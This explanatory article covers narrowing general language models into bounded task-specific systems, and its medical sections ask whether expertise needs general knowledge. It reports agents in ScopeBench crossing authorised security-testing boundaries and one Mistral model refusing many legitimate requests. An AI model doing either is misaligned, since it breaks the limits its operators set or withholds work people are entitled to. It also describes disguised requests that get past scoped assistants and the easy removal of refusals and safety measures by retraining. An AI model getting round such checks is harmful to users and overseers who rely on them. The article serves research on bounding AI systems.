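# Narrowing general foundation models into bounded, task-specific AI systems

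## What it means to narrow a general model, and why it is proposed

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and used for many tasks. The best-known kind is the language model behind a chatbot. Narrowing means making a model that covers fewer tasks or domains, either by deriving it from a foundation model or by training it in the same way. Examples include a programming assistant that handles only code, a classifier that sorts financial news, and a general assistant with no knowledge of virology. Most companies that do this want lower running costs or better accuracy on one job. A smaller group of researchers and campaigners want it for safety, because they think a system with a known limit is easier to trust than one whose abilities nobody can list.

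Narrowing is meant to produce a bound, which is a stated limit on what a system can do rather than on what it has been told to do. If a company instructs a chatbot to discuss only tax returns, an oddly phrased request may get past the instruction, whereas a bound would hold whatever the user typed. Most specialist AI systems now start as general models, so it matters a lot whether removing parts of a general model or retraining it can produce a bound or only a strong tendency to stay on task.

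### How developers narrow a model

A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step to improve a score. For a language model, the score measures how well it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. That text covers law, chemistry, French and football, so weights that predict it well encode some knowledge of each. Nobody decides which weights store which subject. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from AI, describes the weights in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) as inscrutable numbers that researchers understand little better than thoughts in a brain. The model has no separate chemistry file that developers could delete, and the five operations below are all ways to work around that.

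Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as ten thousand questions paired with the answers a company wants. It takes far less compute than the original training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so building a model with 32 billion weights from ten trillion tokens of text takes about 2 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning it on ten million tokens takes about 2 × 10^18, a millionth as many. Fine-tuning makes the desired answers more probable but isn't designed to erase the model's other capabilities, and anyone who wants to reverse the change can do so with similarly little compute.

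Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. For an input $x$ the teacher gives each possible output $y$ a probability $p_T(y|x)$, the student gives it $p_S(y|x)$, and in the standard form training shrinks the gap between the two:

$$\sum_y p_T(y|x)\,\log\frac{p_T(y|x)}{p_S(y|x)}$$

The student therefore learns how much probability the teacher assigned to the right answer and to each wrong one, which is more information than a list of right answers contains. The narrowing comes from the choice of inputs. A student that starts from random weights and is trained only on the teacher's outputs for legal questions learns only what those outputs contain. If the student is already a trained language model, it also carries over what it learned in its earlier training.

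Pruning deletes parts of a trained network, such as neurons, layers or experts. The developer runs text from the wanted domain through the model, scores each part by how much it contributes, deletes the lowest-scoring parts and usually fine-tunes the rest to recover lost performance. Experts exist only in mixture-of-experts models, whose layers hold many sub-networks (the experts) and a router that activates a few of them per token. Experts are tempting to prune because they look like separate parts. Pruning removes the deleted weights from the file, but the model may keep an unwanted skill if the surviving weights also carry it.

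Unlearning changes a trained model's weights so that it loses chosen knowledge. A simple version takes one set of texts to forget and another to retain, and trains the model to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{retain}} - \lambda L_{\text{forget}}$$

where each $L$ is the prediction error on that set and $\lambda$ sets how hard to push. The model gets better at the retained text and worse at the rest. Other versions scramble the network's internal signals whenever the unwanted subject comes up. The formula has a visible weakness: it rewards bad output on the forget set, and a network can produce bad output while still holding most of what it would need for good output.

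Data filtering uses a keyword list or a small classifier to remove a domain from the corpus before training, so the developer does not have to remove it from the model afterwards. However, the developer must choose the domain in advance and pay for a full training run. Filters also miss things, and a model may infer some of the removed material from neighbouring fields.

### Three claims a developer might make

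Suppose a company sells a hospital a model for summarising discharge notes and promises that the model will not write malicious software. That promise could mean three different things.

Saying that a narrowed system cannot write malware could mean only that it does not do so in ordinary use. It responds to requests for malware with a refusal or nonsense, and a batch of test prompts is enough to check this. An instruction, refusal training or a filter in front of the model can produce this behavior. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay against regulating the development of models, presents an extreme version of this approach. It argues that no general-purpose device can be made incapable of harm, so the only sure way to prevent misuse is to deny people access to the model itself and give them a narrow service interface, as ChatGPT was for GPT-4. This restriction applies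 only to the interface and does not limit anyone who has the weights.

The company could instead mean that no prompt will get the system, with its weights as delivered, to produce working malware. Checking this requires skilled people to try hard to draw the capability out, and their failure would support the claim without proving it.

Saying that a narrowed system cannot do a task could also mean that nobody can easily make it do the task. Someone trying to do this may retrain the model as well as prompt it, and the difficulty is the amount of resources they need, such as the number of examples, hours of computing or dollars. Researchers estimate this amount with relearning tests, in which they fine-tune a narrowed model on a fixed budget to see how fast a removed capability returns.

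How strong a guarantee a buyer needs depends on who can change the weights. If the company runs the model on its own servers and allows no fine-tuning, "cannot as delivered" may be enough. If it publishes the weights, the guarantee depends mostly on how hard it is to restore the removed abilities. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay, argues that once a model is open, people can remove most safety measures and generally do. The cases that follow should be judged against all three claims. If a chatbot declines every request outside its job, that so far supports only the claim "does not".

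In older safety-critical industries, developers write a safety case, a structured argument that a product is acceptably safe in a given setting. *Safety Cases* (2024) adapts this practice to AI. The developer first defines everything it wants to deploy, meaning all the AI systems and their supporting infrastructure, and then specifies the unacceptable outcomes. This order matters for narrowed models because a limit on the model does not automatically limit the product. A model with no chemistry in its weights may still read about chemistry on a web page if someone connects it to a search engine.

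### Keeping one domain, or removing one

People use "narrowing" for two tasks that share tools but little else. One is to keep a single domain and remove the rest, as with the financial news classifier. The other is to remove a single domain and keep the rest, as with the assistant without virology knowledge. In both, the retain domain is what the model should still do well, and the forget domain is what it should no longer do. The retain domain is the smaller of the two in the first task and the larger in the second.

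That reversal changes what anyone can check. A developer removing virology can give the model a virology exam and see whether its score falls. If the developer keeps only financial news, the forget domain is everything else, and any test can cover only a sample of it. The motives also differ. Keeping one domain tends to make a model smaller and cheaper, and the developer may not care whether the lost abilities can be restored. People who remove one domain usually do it because the domain is dangerous, so it matters a great deal to them that the removal lasts. Most of the evidence on durability therefore comes from removing one domain, and it does not necessarily apply to models that keep only one. A model cut down to a twentieth of its size may or may not be much harder to restore than one that has unlearned a single subject, because cut-down models have had far less testing for durability.

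The usual test of "everything else" is MMLU, a four-choice exam that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. It has nearly 16,000 questions across 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The best models have scored around 90 per cent for some time, so it no longer separates them, but it still measures how much general knowledge a cut-down model has lost. Guessing scores 25 per cent, so raw scores overstate what a model knows. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, a score of $s$ implies that it knows a fraction $(s - 0.25)/0.75$ of the answers, so a model that scores 40 per cent knows only a fifth. A score of 25 per cent could mean that a model has lost the knowledge or that it can no longer answer multiple-choice questions properly.

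### The case for narrow systems

Most proposals for narrow AI predate good evidence on whether anyone can make a general model narrow, and they differ on what should be narrowed.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, gave the fullest early account of the idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that AI development tends to produce services that each perform a bounded task with bounded time and resources. A comprehensive set of these services, including some that design new services, could together provide general capability without any single system being a general agent. Limiting a service's task does not necessarily limit its knowledge. Drexler accepted that a superb translation service, for example, might need broad knowledge of the world.

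Aguirre divides the problem differently, into autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre sees the danger in systems that combine all three at or above top human level, while systems lacking at least one can be "Tool AI" that people control. Keep The Future Human gives the Go-playing program AlphaGo as an example of a capable but narrow system, and a small language model as an example of one that is general but neither autonomous nor very capable. A developer could therefore keep a system general and limit its autonomy or intelligence instead. Aguirre also argues that the makers of an autonomous system should guarantee its safety with a stated probability and a reason to believe it, as engineers do with failure rates in other safety-critical fields. No current method of narrowing a language model provides such a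 probability.

*Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post from the research group Convergence Analysis, proposes systems that can have large effects, but only within a chosen domain and subject to constraints there. A system is unbounded if nobody can justify an upper limit on its capabilities that would rule out catastrophe. The hope is that some "spiked" ability profiles would be high enough in some respects to deliver much of what people want from superintelligence, but too low in others to be dangerous. The post acknowledges that this works only where people understand the domain well enough to constrain the effects, which excludes automating AI safety research as a whole. It cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a proof of concept.

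AlphaFold and AlphaGo are good evidence that a narrow system can be extremely useful. But their developers trained them on one problem from the beginning instead of narrowing a general model, so they provide little evidence about whether systems derived from a chatbot can be equally confined.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan that staff of the British non-profit ControlAI published in October 2024, turns this demand into a policy. It aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024) lists its safety conditions as no AIs that improve AIs, no AIs capable of breaking out of their environment, no unbounded AIs, and a limit on general intelligence. The condition on unbounded AIs would require developers to show what a system cannot do before running it. That is a lot to ask if, as the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative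 AI*, an interview with ControlAI's director, emphasizes at the start, nobody can yet predict precisely what future systems will be able to do. The critique expects the conditions to be costly and the measures needed to meet them to be unpopular. ControlAI has since drafted a bill against superintelligence for the UK parliament. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* describes it as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law.

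A US bill uses generality in one of its two definitions of superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, it is unlikely to pass Congress. The first definition, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, so it would not cover a program that is superhuman only at chess. The other covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

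Other parts of the bill apply regardless of how broad a system's abilities are. It would ban any system with at least one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes the first of the six as the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. A model that did nothing else would still be banned. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, and Stan's account leaves it unclear whether the operations used to train such a model would count towards the total for a small classifier extracted from it.

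The sponsors' summary from earlier that month, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), comes closer to the idea of a bound. Its definition covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" broad human-level capabilities. This wording puts into legal language the claim that removed capabilities can be restored with little effort, but the summary gives no figure for "easily". News reports of the introduced bill give the definition without the phrase. Under the summary, a new federal agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which assumes that removal works. The summary has no separate category for narrow systems and does not require developers to state or demonstrate a limit.

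### Two doubts

All of this could fail for either of two reasons, and they pull in opposite directions.

The first doubt is that expertise may need generality. A model that reads medical notes has to cope with ordinary English, arithmetic, abbreviations and hints about a patient's home life, and it is hard to say in advance which of these a developer could remove without harm. *Bounded AI might be viable* treats the question as open and draws analogies from human psychology. People's scores on different mental tests rise and fall together, which suggests a common core, yet someone with dyscalculia can struggle badly with numbers while the rest of their intelligence is intact. Neural networks differ from brains, though, and the more direct evidence, including MIT experiments in which skills overlap inside small networks, is mixed and needs its own discussion. If this doubt is right, a developer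 who removes enough to really limit the model will also damage the skill they wanted to keep.

The other is that removal may only hide a capability. A model can fail every question on a subject because the knowledge is gone or because training has blocked access to it, and an exam gives the same result in both cases. Retraining can distinguish the two. If a short course of fine-tuning restores the subject far faster than it would teach it to a similar model that had never seen it, much of the knowledge was still in the weights, and the developer had mostly suppressed the capability after promising that the model would not have it.

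## Fine-tuning a model to answer only one kind of request

Some shopping chatbots give coding advice when asked because they run on general-purpose models. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues at IBM Research (2024) compared the usual ways to prevent this. They wanted a model to answer requests relevant to its task and refuse all others, which they call scoping. The model also had to refuse kinds of irrelevant requests not seen in training, since no developer can list everything a customer might type.

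### Prompts, training and circuit breakers

The team used three open models with seven or eight billion weights: Mistral-7B, IBM's Granite-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the requests came from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks, which the team sorted into eight categories. These include sentiment analysis (deciding whether a film review is favourable), summarising, story writing and "program execution", where the model works out what a described function would return. In each experiment, some categories contained requests the model should answer and others supplied examples of requests it should refuse, normally with 2,048 prompts of each kind. The team then tested the model on all the categories, plus maths word problems and general requests such as recipes. The tests included kinds of request the model had never practised refusing.

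The simplest method is a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message. For example, it can instruct the model to answer only requests about sentiment analysis and to reply "I cannot answer that" to the rest. This doesn't change the model's weights. The other methods kept this prompt and added training.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on wanted requests paired with correct answers and on unwanted requests paired with the sentence "I cannot answer that."

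Preference learning trains the model to make one of two replies to the same request more probable relative to the other. The preferred reply is the real answer for a wanted request and the refusal for an unwanted one. The team used direct preference optimization, a version that also penalizes the model for drifting far from its original behavior.

Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024 to stop models producing dangerous text, act on the network's internal signals instead of its replies. Write $h_0(x)$ for the signals that request $x$ produces at chosen layers of the original model, and $h(x)$ for the same signals after training. For wanted requests $x_a$ and unwanted requests $x_r$, training minimises a weighted sum of

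$$\lVert h_0(x_a)-h(x_a)\rVert^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \max\{0,\ \cos(h_0(x_r),h(x_r))\}$$

The squared distance keeps the signals for wanted requests where they were. The cosine term pushes the signals for unwanted requests towards a right angle to the originals, which breaks the model's handling of those requests. The model then often repeats a single token, which the team counted as a refusal.

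The team also tried circuit breakers on top of supervised fine-tuning. They tried a probe as well, a small separate classifier that uses the model's internal signals to allow or block each request.

### What worked, and when

Yunis and colleagues give exact rates for Mistral-7B in two arrangements. In one, the model was meant to perform six categories of language task and was trained to refuse program execution and maths problems. The other reversed these roles. All figures below are percentages.

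| Method | Language job: wanted requests accepted | Practised kinds refused | New kinds refused | Maths and program job: wanted requests accepted | Practised kinds refused | New kinds refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 90 | 70 | 42 | 84 | 33 | 28 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99 | 95 | 28 | 100 | 99 | 52 |
| Preference learning | 99 | 100 | 54 | 99 | 100 | 78 |
| Circuit breakers | 90 | 100 | 79 | 84 | 100 | 96 |
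| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 93 | 100 | 54 | 74 | 100 | 64 |
| Probe | 81 | 100 | 91 | 96 | 100 | 93 |

Every kind of training was better than the prompt alone at getting the model to refuse the kinds of request it had practised refusing. The model was much worse at refusing new kinds of request. After supervised fine-tuning for the language job, it refused only 28 per cent of them, fewer than with the prompt alone, though these averages cover just two categories and vary a lot. Supervised fine-tuning did improve answers on the language tasks, which scored 0.46 out of 1 on a rough measure of quality, against 0.25 for both the prompt and circuit breakers.

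The study nonetheless recommends supervised fine-tuning in most cases, based on a different experiment. The team trained models to do a single category of task and drew a fixed number of refusal examples from more and more other categories. Circuit breakers did relatively better when there were few categories, but supervised fine-tuning was much stronger when there were many. The results in the table are a reason for some caution, since the model fine-tuned for the maths and program job had refusal examples from six categories and still answered about half of the new kinds of request. Diverse examples help supervised fine-tuning a lot, but they don't guarantee that the model will refuse new kinds of request.

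The likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning rewards any rule that produces the right replies in training. If all the refusal examples are requests for sums and code, a model that learns to refuse only those will score perfectly in training but still answer a request for a recipe. When the examples cover many categories, such a narrow rule fails, and a rule closer to "refuse anything outside the task" becomes the easier one to learn.

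Circuit breakers depend less on this variety, possibly because they affect more of the prompt. In measurements of the model's internal signals, circuit breakers changed the signals throughout a prompt, whereas supervised fine-tuning and preference learning changed them only near the end. The change from circuit breakers was smaller on unfamiliar requests, but still clearly larger than under the other methods. The team suspects that very diverse refusal examples make circuit breakers hard to optimise, because training has to push many different patterns to right angles at once. Small differences in the number of training steps also caused large swings in circuit breakers' performance.

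A developer needs to include refusal examples in the fine-tuning data. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained three models only to estimate the nutrients in meals described in English. Before this training, the models recognised 98.8 per cent of unrelated requests as having nothing to do with food. Afterwards they recognised only 22.6 per cent, and one answered "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate figure. The training narrowed the models' behaviour in a sense, but it also removed most of their ability to notice off-topic requests, which a scoped assistant needs.

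Most of the IBM team's scoping methods worked quite well with as few as 128 examples. The team was also able to restrict a model to summarising news while it refused to summarise other text.

### Why this shows "does not" and not "cannot"

Yunis and colleagues also attacked their scoped Mistral models, assuming that an attacker could change only the user's message. The system prompt and supervised fine-tuning did poorly, and preference learning had many failures. Circuit breakers and the probe did better, although the probe also rejected requests the model was meant to answer. The team reported that no method was close to perfect.

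These results support the claim that a scoped model usually does not answer off-topic requests. They count against the claim that the model, as delivered, cannot answer them, since a model that answers half of the undisguised requests of a new kind fails that standard even without an attack.

Refusals give even less protection against someone who holds the weights. The training in this study used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra numbers alongside them. Anyone who has the two parts as separate files can delete the extra numbers and recover the general model without any training. A company can prevent this by merging the parts before release, but someone could still retrain the model.

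How much retraining it would take to recover a model's other abilities depends on what fine-tuning does to them. The classic evidence is now three years old and comes from very small networks. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained a model to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings in which b always occurred once more than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one. After fine-tuning with small adjustments, the model did badly at its old task, but deleting between 5 and 15 neurons revived the old skill. Fine-tuning had left the ability in place and added a small change on top of it, which the researchers call a wrapper.

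They also ran an early form of relearning test on models that write children's stories. One fine-tuning method cut the share of stories with a plot twist to 12 per cent, the same as in a comparison model that had never been trained on twists. The researchers then trained both kinds of model to write twists. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned models produced them in 44 or 56 per cent of stories, depending on the size of the adjustments in the earlier fine-tuning, against 31 per cent for the comparison model. After 300 steps, the figures were 81 or 69 per cent against 44. By 3,000 steps, the comparison model had caught up. The suppressed ability therefore gave the fine-tuned models a head start, but a limited one on a skill this easy to teach. Larger adjustments during fine-tuning also changed more of the internal computation in some of the counting experiments, so the wrapper finding can't be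 generalised to all fine-tuning.

Newer work on larger models mostly points the same way. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models of seven and eight billion weights on narrow jobs. After one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, had learned to sort short commands into seven types, its score on a set of maths problems fell from 39.3 per cent to zero, and its scores on two programming tests fell from 56.1 to 1.8 and from 63.8 to zero. Its average on twelve tests that only require choosing between given answers fell much less, from about 66 to about 58. The researchers then froze the fine-tuned model and attached a side network about 0.13 per cent of its size, which adjusts the model's internal signals just before output. The maths score rose to 35.8 and the programming scores to 36.0 and 23.2. The method for generating the side network had learned from general examples, so a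 little of the recovered skill may come from those. But a network that small probably can't hold most of what a model needs to write programs, so it seems more likely that the fine-tuned model still had much of the ability and had stopped using it.

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) show how unpredictable the losses are. They fine-tuned two smaller models separately on each of seven tasks and compared their scores on nine unrelated tests before and after. Of the 126 comparisons, 55 scores rose by at least three points, 41 barely changed and 30 fell. A few of the falls were drastic. One model trained on medical questions went from 93.0 to 1.1 per cent on school maths. So fine-tuning for one job does not reliably make a model narrower. They recovered about 81 per cent of the lost performance on average by filtering the difference between the old and new weights, without retraining.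 This is weaker evidence that the abilities survived, because the repair requires the original weights, which already contain those abilities.

They also found that fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken refusals. In four of the six fine-tuned models they checked, refusal of harmful requests fell, although nothing in the training concerned safety. A Llama model's refusal rate fell from 88 to 75.5 per cent after training on puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to. Retraining a scoped model for an unrelated reason may also weaken its off-topic refusals.

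Researchers are still working out how to measure the effects of fine-tuning in large models. *TuCo* (2025) proposes a way to quantify how much fine-tuning contributes to a single response. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers formal definitions to distinguish training that brings out an existing ability from training that teaches a new one.

### Agents with a stated scope

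An agent, a model that uses tools over many steps to complete a task, can leave its scope through its actions as well as its answers. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) studied this in authorised security testing, where a client hires someone to break into its systems and states which parts are off limits. They gave eight models 30 simulated tasks that could be completed only by crossing the stated boundary, so the right outcome was to stop without finishing.

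Agents stayed within scope in 34.4 to 86.7 per cent of runs, depending on the model. The model with the highest rate completed only 12.2 per cent of the tasks when the restrictions were lifted, so its result may partly reflect weakness. But capability alone does not explain the differences between models. Claude Opus 4.8 completed more of the unrestricted tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (81.1 against 71.1 per cent) and stayed within scope about twice as often (70.0 against 34.4 per cent).

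These violation rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, where an agent usually has a permitted way to reach its goal. The AI judge that reviewed the runs also flagged some runs with no violation. Correcting for that raises the range to between 38.1 and 95.6 per cent, still far too high for a stated scope to serve as a reliable limit. Across all eight models, a formal document with enumerated rules produced almost the same rate of violations as a casual message. Caldwell and colleagues conclude that companies should state the scope clearly but rely on technical containment and monitoring to enforce it.

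### When refusal is enough

A retailer could reasonably argue that it never needed a bound on what the model answers. It runs the model on its own servers, and its customers are not attackers. An off-topic response, such as a poem, costs a fraction of a cent to generate and at worst leads to an embarrassing screenshot.

For plain off-topic questions, good models do what this retailer wants with no extra training. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to set up 21 single-purpose assistants, such as a bank helper and a medical scheduler, and gave them exam questions from outside their jobs. The flagship models Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 refused between 95 and 99.9 per cent of these questions and accepted about 95 per cent or more of legitimate requests. The small open model Llama 3.1 8B refused only 25 per cent of the off-topic questions, so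 a company using a small model would have more reason to fine-tune. It would also have to watch for excessive refusal, which may annoy customers more than an occasional off-topic answer. One Mistral model in the test refused almost every off-topic question but also refused more than a quarter of legitimate requests.

Some on-topic requests still need a refusal. *ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2025) studies questions that look related to a retrieved document but that the document doesn't answer. It cites earlier work that found these questions to be the leading cause of convincing but wrong answers from business assistants. A habit of saying "I can't answer that" is useful here whether or not the model could have done something else.

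The retailer's argument depends on who is using the model. When Lei and colleagues disguised the off-topic questions as part of the assistant's job, GPT-5's refusal rate fell from 98 to 63 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 stayed above 95 per cent, but the team found another disguise that got both GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model to answer a coding question. Few customers would go to that trouble for free programming help, so a shop can ignore them. But a supplier that promises a hospital its model will not write malicious software has to take disguised requests into account, because anyone who wants malware from a note-summarising tool has a strong reason to disguise the request.

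## Medical language models and the need for general knowledge

A hospital that buys a note-summarising model wants it to be very good at medicine, but doesn't need it to know anything about writing software. Whether anyone can build such a model depends on how much of medical skill is general skill. Medicine is the best field in which to study this, because researchers have compared specialist and general models there more than in any other field. But most of these comparisons test whether extra medical training improves a general model. Very few test whether a model can be good at medicine while being bad at most other things, as a bounded model would have to be.

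### What extra medical training adds

In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models through 30 medical tests, from licensing-exam questions and medical calculations to finding errors in clinical notes. Software can check the answers to 19 of the tests, and other language models grade the rest, such as replies to patients' questions. The main score is a weighted win rate, which measures how often a model does better than the others, not the share of questions it answers correctly. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on the 19 software-checked tests, at 0.663.

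The six medical models all began as general models, which their developers then trained further on medical material. The table compares each model's results on the checkable tests with those of the general model it came from.

| Medical model | Win rate | General model it came from | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 0.378 | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 |
| MedGemma 4B 1.5 | 0.376 | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 |
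| MedGemma 27B | 0.502 | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 |
| AntAngelMed 100B | 0.552 | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 0.552 | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.500 |
| Baichuan-M3 | 0.598 | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 |

Medical training produced modest gains in most of these pairs. The AntAngelMed gain is doubtful because Warner and colleagues elsewhere list the same two models at 0.489 and 0.487.

Baichuan-M2's result is the hardest to interpret. It is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, while the base model it is compared with here is instruction-tuned and answers more directly. Reasoning training usually raised scores in Medmarks even when it was unrelated to medicine, so it is unclear how much of Baichuan-M2's lead came from medical data. Qwen3 30B-A3B, a newer general reasoning model of similar size, narrowly beat it with 0.559, but the two models' differences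 in age and design could also affect their scores.

The medical models look better on the open-ended tests, where Baichuan-M2 beat the same Qwen3 model by 0.476 to 0.413 and Baichuan-M3 beat its own base by 0.568 to 0.516. Baichuan-M3 ranked third of the twelve models given these tests, behind GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 but ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Medical training may therefore improve the usefulness of a model's answers more than their accuracy, although the grader is itself a language model and may score answers differently than doctors would.

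General improvements to a model can help more than specialization. Qwen3 4B Thinking, a general reasoning model with four billion parameters, scored 0.483 on the checkable tests, about 0.1 above MedGemma 4B and close to MedGemma 27B, which is nearly seven times its size.

Every Medmarks test is medical, so the results can't show whether the medical models lost other abilities. A German team, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), checked for such losses in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*. They selected 7.3 million medical documents from a large collection of German web pages and used them to train three general models: a Qwen and a Mistral model with about seven billion weights each, and a Mistral model with 24 billion. They used continued pretraining, in which a model keeps predicting the next token as in its original training, but only on medical text. Each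 of the smaller models took about three days to train on 64 processors.

This training weakened the models' ability to follow instructions, so the team merged each one with the general model it came from. If the two sets of weights in some part of the network point in directions separated by an angle $\Omega$, the merged weights are

$$w = \frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,w_{\text{general}} + \frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,w_{\text{medical}}$$

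where $t$ runs from 0 (all general) to 1 (all medical) and varies between layers. The finished specialist is literally part general model.

The smaller models clearly improved. Averaged over four German medical tests, Qwen rose from 59.1 to 65.3 per cent and the smaller Mistral from 49.7 to 56.5. The 24-billion-parameter model rose only from 71.9 to 74.9, and when GPT-4.1-mini compared that model's answers to medical questions with those of its base model, the base model won more often. The merged version of the smaller Mistral also mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, up from 12 before.

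Some of the improvement had little to do with medicine. Doll and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen on the same amount of random German web text, less than one per cent of it medical. Its score rose to 61.7, against 64.9 for the medical copy before merging, so almost half of the gain may have come from more training on German text. The scores have standard errors of about 1.6 points, so this estimate is very rough.

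Specialising also did not make the smaller models narrower. On five non-medical tests in German, Qwen's average rose from 60.5 to 63.4 per cent and the smaller Mistral's from 47.7 to 50.8. The German Qwen model improved at medicine too, and its school maths score rose from 58.2 to 66.9. The larger model's maths score fell from 65.0 to 56.9, but its overall average barely changed.

### Medical models that did worse

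Fine-tuning a model on medical data doesn't always improve its grasp of medical language. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared the general Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data. In one test, the models were given an extract from a patient's record and had to choose the right definition of a medical term from five options. The general model got 76.1 per cent right and UltraMedical 74.1, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other test, which asked whether a word in a record was specialist jargon, the general model scored 58.8 per cent and UltraMedical 53.1, where guessing would score 50. Of the 368 items that only UltraMedical got wrong, 367 were cases where it labelled an ordinary word, such as "tablet" or "addiction", as jargon.

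This comparison covers a single pair of models, and Keng and Sun accept that something other than the medical data could explain the difference. Their measurements of how much each part of the network contributed directly to the answer are more useful here. Largely the same parts contributed most in both models, but UltraMedical gave some of them more weight, which resembles the thin wrapper that Jain and colleagues found in much smaller networks. When Keng and Sun adjusted those weights, UltraMedical recovered three of the points it had lost on the jargon test.

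Keng and Sun also found parts of the general model that recognise jargon in both medicine and materials science. One of these, taken alone, identified materials-science terms correctly 76.9 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the whole model. They chose it after testing about a thousand parts, so its score is somewhat inflated. Still, a developer who tried to cut materials science out of this model might well damage its performance in medicine.

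Two other comparisons favour general models. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of real clinical text, reports that most medical models do worse than their general counterparts. It attributes this partly to outdated base models and partly to training data mainly from biomedical papers, which read very differently from patients' records. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) reports a test on wound photographs in which ChatGPT scored 72.5 per cent and Claude 62.1 per cent, both ahead of the medical models. Neither version of MedGemma beat plain Gemma 3.

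Medical models seem to beat general ones in one part of the results from *MEDSYN* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *MEDSYN* tested 18 models on difficult published cases with scans, laboratory results and microscope images. The models had to choose the final diagnosis from four options. In cardiology and respiratory medicine, three medical models with seven or eight billion weights averaged 64.1 per cent, compared with 60.0 for five proprietary general models and 46.2 for open general models about ten times the medical models' size. Chen and colleagues suggest that medical training captures links between, say, a heart trace and what the heart is doing better than size alone does.

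The evidence for that is weak. The scores are all multiples of one thirteenth, so this group apparently has only 13 cases, and the specialists lead the proprietary models by only about half a case on average. Two of the specialists and Claude Opus 4.5 each got ten of the 13 right.

Across all 452 cases, the three specialists scored between 28 and 38 per cent, while the proprietary models scored between 55 and 63. Two of the specialists beat the general model they came from, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which scored 33, but its general successor, Qwen3-VL 8B, scored 39 and beat all three. Developers can combine both gains by repeating the medical training on each new general model, and Warner and colleagues expect that to bring further improvement.

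### Frontier models and clinical products

General models have done well on medical exams for some time. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) reports that GPT-4, using a prompting method called Medprompt, scored 90.2 per cent on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US licensing exam. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the best of fourteen models scored 94.7 per cent on MedQA, against 87 per cent for human experts, but scored below the experts on another exam, MedMCQA. MedGemma 27B beat only two of the larger models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. MedQA is now close to useless for ranking the best systems. *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Darwin, a model from the medical AI company OpenEvidence, answered every question correctly.

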